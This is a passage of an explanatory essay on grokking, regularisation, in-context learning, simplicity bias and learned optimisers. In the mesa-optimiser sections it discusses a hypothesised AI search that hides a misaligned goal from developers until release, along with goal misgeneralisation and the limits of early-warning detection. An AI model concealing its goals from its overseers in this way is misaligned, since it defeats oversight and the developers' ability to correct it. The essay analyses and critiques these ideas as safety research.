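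Liu and colleagues also tried to change single facts stored in the BERT models. One editing method worked better on models trained without dropout, while another worked about equally well with or without it. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact. This fits the calculation that dropout favours redundancy, and it may explain why dropout did harm. If a model never sees a text twice, dropout has little memorising to prevent, and the neurons that store the extra copies could be used for something else.

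Dropout should be more useful when text repeats. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposed using no dropout during the first pass and increasing it with each further pass. Kim and colleagues didn't include dropout in their tuning but expected it to improve their results further. The single-pass experiments therefore don't contradict the hypothesis, which is about whether a network learns a rule or memorises examples, but they mean that dropout can't explain why most current language models generalise.

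### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use information from its prompt to do a task it hasn't seen before. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether this ability lasts. They trained small 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth picture to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. But each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store all 1,600 labels in its weights.

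To see which method the network used, they tested it on sequences with random labels, where only copying could work. Accuracy rose early in training and later fell as the network gradually switched from copying labels to storing them, although the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, while most of these runs lasted up to 50 million.

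When Singh and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, the network kept its ability to copy for as long as they trained it. When the penalty was too strong, the ability faded again, and the network didn't learn to store the labels either. Weight decay on the attention layers alone didn't stop the fading. The ability faded less when they applied weight decay only to the picture encoder or only to the layers of ordinary neurons, where other research suggests that transformers store facts.

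Varma and colleagues explain this by efficiency. Copying from the context works for any character, so weight decay should favour this general algorithm once there are enough labels to store. The effect of the data fits this explanation, because storing labels should require larger weights with each new character, but not necessarily with each new picture of a familiar one. With 12,800 characters and 20 pictures of each, the ability faded more slowly than with 1,600 characters and 160 pictures of each, although both sets had 256,000 pictures.

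This is some of the best evidence outside arithmetic that weight decay affects which solution a network keeps. The network had already learned to copy, so weight decay did more than help it get past an obstacle to learning. The runs without weight decay, which used Adam, moved away from the general solution over tens of millions of steps. This is evidence against the idea that gradient descent favours general solutions as a rule.

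Singh and colleagues suggest that this happens because attention always gives some weight to the wrong pictures. A stored label doesn't have this problem, so it can achieve a slightly lower cross-entropy. They inferred from the effect of the penalty that copying needs a smaller weight norm, but didn't measure each circuit's norm separately.

The networks were small and never trained on ordinary text. The ability also faded when Singh and colleagues replaced the pictures of characters with word representations from LLaMA models, but the task was still to match examples with labels. In ordinary text, a few words are very common and most are rare. When the characters' frequencies were moderately uneven in this way, the ability peaked much later and then faded slowly. This may be one reason nobody had reported the same fading in large language models at the time.

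### A report of grokking during pretraining

If a model sees each text about once, it is hard to tell when it has memorised something. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report that grokking still happens in this setting, but at different times for different kinds of text. They studied OLMoE, a public language model with 7 billion weights, using ten copies saved at different points in its training.

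They counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they gave each copy light extra training in following instructions and tested it on benchmarks for mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. They then matched groups of training texts with groups of similar benchmark questions. Benchmark accuracy rose some time after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts the model learned later.

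However, a low, stable loss is a poor measure of memorising. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a text can level off before the model has seen it, and that earlier studies might have called this generalisation. A language model that memorised in the way networks did in the arithmetic experiments would have a low loss on its training texts and a much higher loss on unseen texts from the same sources.

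The delay may also have a simpler cause, since answering a mathematics question is often harder than predicting the next word of a mathematical text. The grouping probably also made the rise look more sudden. Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently, so accuracy in each group had to rise around that time.

Their measurements of the model's internals are more relevant to the hypothesis. Each layer of OLMoE contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. After the loss on a text had levelled off, the choice of experts became more similar between texts and more consistent from layer to layer. That suggests the model was still finding computations it could reuse across texts. But without evidence that it had memorised those texts first, this isn't grokking as Power and colleagues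 used the word.

### Are smooth loss curves made of small jumps?

Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum suggested that the smooth loss curve of a language model could be the sum of many small sudden changes, so sudden changes could be common without appearing in the loss. Suppose a new circuit helps with one token in 10,000, and raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by about 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the final losses of runs with different random seeds typically varied by about 0.008.

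Michaud and colleagues proposed a related idea in 2023 to explain why the loss often follows a power law. They called the separate skills a model learns "quanta". Suppose the k-th most useful skill lowers the loss by an amount proportional to 1/k², and the model learns the skills in order of usefulness. The loss that remains after n skills is then roughly proportional to 1/n, so the curve is smooth even if the model learns each skill all at once.

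The formation of an induction head is a change large enough to see, because the head helps predict so much of the text. Smaller changes are harder to establish. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked nine public models with 410 million to 13 billion weights during training, and recorded when each first passed a fixed level of accuracy on each of 91 simple tasks. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then writing it in capitals.

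The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means identical orders. (The researchers report 45 pairs of models, although nine models make only 36.) Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic and complex reasoning came late. Combined tasks usually came after their component tasks. But the order was consistent only when the researchers counted a task as learned at a fixed level of accuracy, not at a share of each model's best score.

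These results support the idea that a smooth loss curve hides separate skills, but they don't show that models learn the skills suddenly, because performance that improves gradually also passes a fixed level at some point. Liu and colleagues used about 20 saved copies of each model from the first trillion tokens of training, about 50 billion tokens apart. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed over about 2.5 billion tokens in the models they studied, so a change that quick could easily have fallen between two copies.

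The scoring can also make gradual progress look sudden, even if no circuit forms suddenly. An answer counted as correct only if it was exactly right. If an answer has five tokens and the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 50% to 90%, the chance of getting them all right rises from 3% to 59%.

The order in which models learn tasks is more direct evidence about whether parts have to line up. If models learn simple skills first and then combine them, many parts of a complex skill are useful before the whole works. The wait should then be closer to the wait for a staircase function than to the wait for sparse parity. Dong's small estimates for the final jump in Pythia also suggest this.

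## The argument about learned optimisers

If language models build complex skills out of simpler ones, developers have some chance of anticipating a dangerous skill. *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* (December 2022), the forum post by orthonormal that Chan was answering, argued that they might get no such warning. It suggested that a network could first learn many narrow habits and then abruptly replace them with an internal search for actions that serve some goal.

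Researchers call a network that contains such a search a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser. Training is an optimisation, but a learned optimiser also optimises while it runs, for example by comparing several plans and choosing the best. A chess network is a learned optimiser if it compares lines of play several moves ahead, but not if it only looks up memorised positions. The search's objective only has to agree with the training objective on the training data, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that nothing guarantees the two are the same.

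### From habits to a search

The argument starts with a network that has memorised the best action for every situation in a complex environment. Training continues, with some regularisation. A circuit that picks up on regularities and plans accordingly could be much simpler than all those memorised actions, and it doesn't have to replace them all at once. Using the search in some set of situations makes the network simpler if

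complexity of the memorised actions > complexity of the search + complexity of specifying the situations.

Suppose the memorised actions for one set of situations have a complexity of 1,000, the search 600 and the specification 100. Switching to search then reduces the total complexity by 300. A second set whose memorised actions have a complexity of only 300 would not justify building a search by itself. But since the search already exists, switching the second set adds only another specification of 100, which reduces the total by a further 200.

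Training selects the search only for choosing the right actions in training, so its goal in other situations is arbitrary. The search might also be far more capable than the habits it replaces, just as humans became far more capable once they could accumulate knowledge across generations. orthonormal thinks such a search could have enough spare capacity to work out that training is selecting it, and could then behave as the developers want until the product is released. Grokking experiments are evidence about the abrupt switch, but not about whether a search would hide its goal.

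Chan denied that grokking provides a mechanism for this. But Chan's hypothesis would support much of the argument if an internal search were the kind of simple general solution it describes.

### Would regularisers favour a search?

orthonormal's inequality is about short descriptions, and on that measure the case for search is good. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the same argument: a search can have a very low Kolmogorov complexity and still produce arbitrarily complex behaviour, and its advantage over stored actions grows as the environment becomes more varied. This is the crossing argument of Varma and colleagues, with situations in place of sums.

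Weight decay, however, doesn't always favour short programs. A search program is short partly because it can repeat the same few lines, but a network that passes its input through each layer only once needs separate weights for every stage. The number of extra weights may be modest. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with k layers that can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. The paper also proves that gradient-based training can find this solution, but only from carefully chosen examples with the reasoning written out.

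A network that searches must also learn what each action leads to. The rule for modular addition stays the same however many sums the network is trained on, but a more varied environment has more consequences to learn. The weights needed for searching therefore grow with variety too, and the crossing argument alone doesn't show whether they grow more slowly than the weights needed for habits.

Networks can learn to search without being designed to. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers could read plans from the network's internal activity, and the way these plans developed suggested that the agent was searching, including by considering alternatives. This supports the claim that training can produce a learned optimiser, but it isn't evidence that one would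 appear abruptly.

### Would the search arrive suddenly?

A search needs at least three parts: predictions of what each action would lead to, a way to score the results, and a way to choose between the actions. Predictions are useful by themselves, especially in a language model, which is trained entirely to predict. Looking one move ahead is also useful before the network can look five moves ahead. Learning to search should therefore be closer to learning a staircase function than to learning sparse parity. If none of the parts helped without the others, the search would form slowly and then lower the loss suddenly, like a product of three small factors.

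orthonormal's own account has this gradual character, because the search first takes over a few easy situations and then more. So does the post's main illustration, in which a network learns to predict the night sky. The network memorises the paths of the planets, then replaces them with epicycles (circles moving on circles), and later replaces those with Kepler's laws. Epicycles are the sort of intermediate solution that Varma and colleagues say must be missing for a sharp transition.

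Vikrant Varma gave this as a reason to expect semi-grokking to be rare in realistic tasks, in an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP. The same reason also makes a clean jump from habits to search less likely.

Another commenter on the post asked why, if networks are grokking things all the time, researchers see double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again. The commenter answered that general patterns vary widely in how hard they are to find, while memorised answers are all roughly as hard to find as each other. A network would then learn easy patterns first, mostly memorise for a while, and find the hard patterns last. On this account, the general solutions that come after memorising are the last in a long series, not a single alternative to memorising.

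A sudden change is still possible if the network has already learned most of the parts for other reasons. In the product model, only the factors that are still small add to the delay. A language model that already predicts consequences well and can judge outcomes might need only a small addition to start searching. This is probably the best version of orthonormal's argument, but it relies on parts that were useful separately, not on a long hidden build-up of parts that were useless until the end.

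### General but not intended

The safety argument doesn't depend entirely on general solutions appearing suddenly. Several general solutions can give the same outputs on every input from the training task and differ elsewhere. Regularisers influence which of the solutions that fit the training data is learned, but this influence doesn't depend on which one the developers intended.

Harshay Shah and colleagues made this problem prominent in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) summarises their result as showing that networks converge to the simplest function that fits the data, which is a shortcut if some irrelevant feature also predicts the answers. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) tested this with collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. Networks with ReLU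 neurons were prone to shortcuts, but changing the activation function shifted the preference towards one half of the collage or the other. So the network's design partly determines which feature counts as simple.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested the effect of weight decay directly. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string fitted two rules equally well:

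- **Counting:** accept the string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nesting:** accept it only if, in addition, no bracket closes before its partner opens.

All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "))((())(", which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule. Most networks followed one rule or the other consistently. Weight decay made them more consistent, but it favoured counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in networks with two.

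Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay classified the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone, a crude rule that they didn't use on ordinary strings. With weight decay, every one-layer network used the counting rule. This supports the claim that regularisers favour systematic rules, but the counting rule would still have been wrong if the developers had wanted the networks to check nesting.

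More data doesn't always help either. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. Each candidate solution has a total cost of

length of the rule + number of examples × extra bits needed per example.

The second term covers what the rule fails to predict. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 extra bits per example, the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and 0.1 extra, and a third rule takes 11,000 bits and no extra because it also exploits peculiarities of where each example came from. (The numbers are invented.)

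| Training examples | Shortcut | Intended rule | Rule that exploits the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| 200,000 | 100,100 | 21,000 | 11,000 |

The intended rule gives the shortest description of the data only between 2,250 and 100,000 examples. With more data, the shortest description comes from a solution that may fail when examples come from a new source. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits, in which colour was an easy shortcut and a pattern of pixels at the edge identified the source. They report that networks moved between features in the order the theory predicts. Because the theory measures simplicity by description length, the result may not carry over exactly to weight decay, but it means that a dataset large enough to favour a general solution can be too large to favour the intended one.

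For a learned optimiser, the equivalent mistake is searching for ways to achieve the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained agents in simple games with an intended goal and a proxy, a different goal that calls for the same behaviour on most levels. On levels where the two goals called for different behaviour, some agents did badly at the intended goal but were still capable enough to pursue the proxy, although training never used the proxy as a reward. Whether these agents searched internally makes little difference to the outcome, but a capable search would probably pursue a wrong goal more effectively than a set of habits would.

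### Could developers see it coming?

The circuit for modular addition grew for thousands of steps before test accuracy changed, so someone who knew what to measure could have watched it form. Nanda and colleagues describe three ways such progress measures might work for larger models. If researchers learn to explain large models in detail, they can track the parts of a mechanism directly. If they can fully explain only small models, they might still learn from those what to look for in large ones, as happened with induction heads. If large models remain impossible for people to understand, automated tools or measures that don't depend on the task might still detect a change.

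They find the second possibility relatively plausible and say they are cautiously optimistic. But their analysis took a lot of manual work on a tiny network, and their measures relied on a finished circuit. Nobody would have a finished circuit for the first dangerous search of its kind, though small planning agents like the Sokoban player might show what to look for.

Varma told Filan that grokking first interested alignment researchers partly because it looked like a network that behaves normally and then suddenly understands something. Varma called that similarity superficial and said a better reason to study grokking is that it may help explain which kinds of programs training tends to find. He also said that the memorising and general circuits share far more of their large weights than expected by chance. A new circuit may therefore not show up as a separate group of weights becoming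 active.

Barez and colleagues report that nearly all the evidence for early warning signs is retrospective: researchers studied a finished mechanism, then looked for it in earlier copies of the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is an exception, because it predicted when small transformers would learn induction. Howe trained 30 networks that differed only in their random seeds and raised an alarm when the previous-token head reached a set strength. The networks learned induction a median of 975 steps after the alarm, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

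The alarm typically came 84% of the way to the new ability, and Howe used this to forecast that the ability would arrive at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. For example, an alarm on day 84 would mean an arrival between days 93 and 114. Howe fixed this rule before testing it on five networks at a new learning rate, and the forecast was right for all five.

Howe also trained networks that could never learn induction, to check for false alarms. There were none at first, but in a language where the previous word was useful for another reason, the alarm went off in all ten such networks. Howe fixed this by also requiring the behaviour itself to improve slightly. The parts of a learned optimiser are probably also useful separately, which makes a sudden change less likely but means that finding one part is little evidence that the rest will follow.

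Howe says this is far from practical use, since it covers one ability in small models and most worrying abilities have no known precursor. A company also trains its largest model only once, without comparison runs in which the ability can't form. Even in small networks learning arithmetic, Howe found no forecasting rule that kept false alarms to 5%, because some networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than networks that later did generalise.

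Other forecasts use behaviour alone. Barez and colleagues describe work by Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Developers could use this method to predict that a model will soon be able to plan, but not what it will plan for.

Li and colleagues come closer to that problem. They could usually use a network's attention patterns on ordinary strings to predict whether it would apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. Some attention heads that predicted the rule worked against it, so a useful warning sign doesn't have to be part of the mechanism. However, Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules in advance and had hundreds of networks to compare. Developers looking for an unintended goal may have only one model and no list of the goals it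 might have learned.
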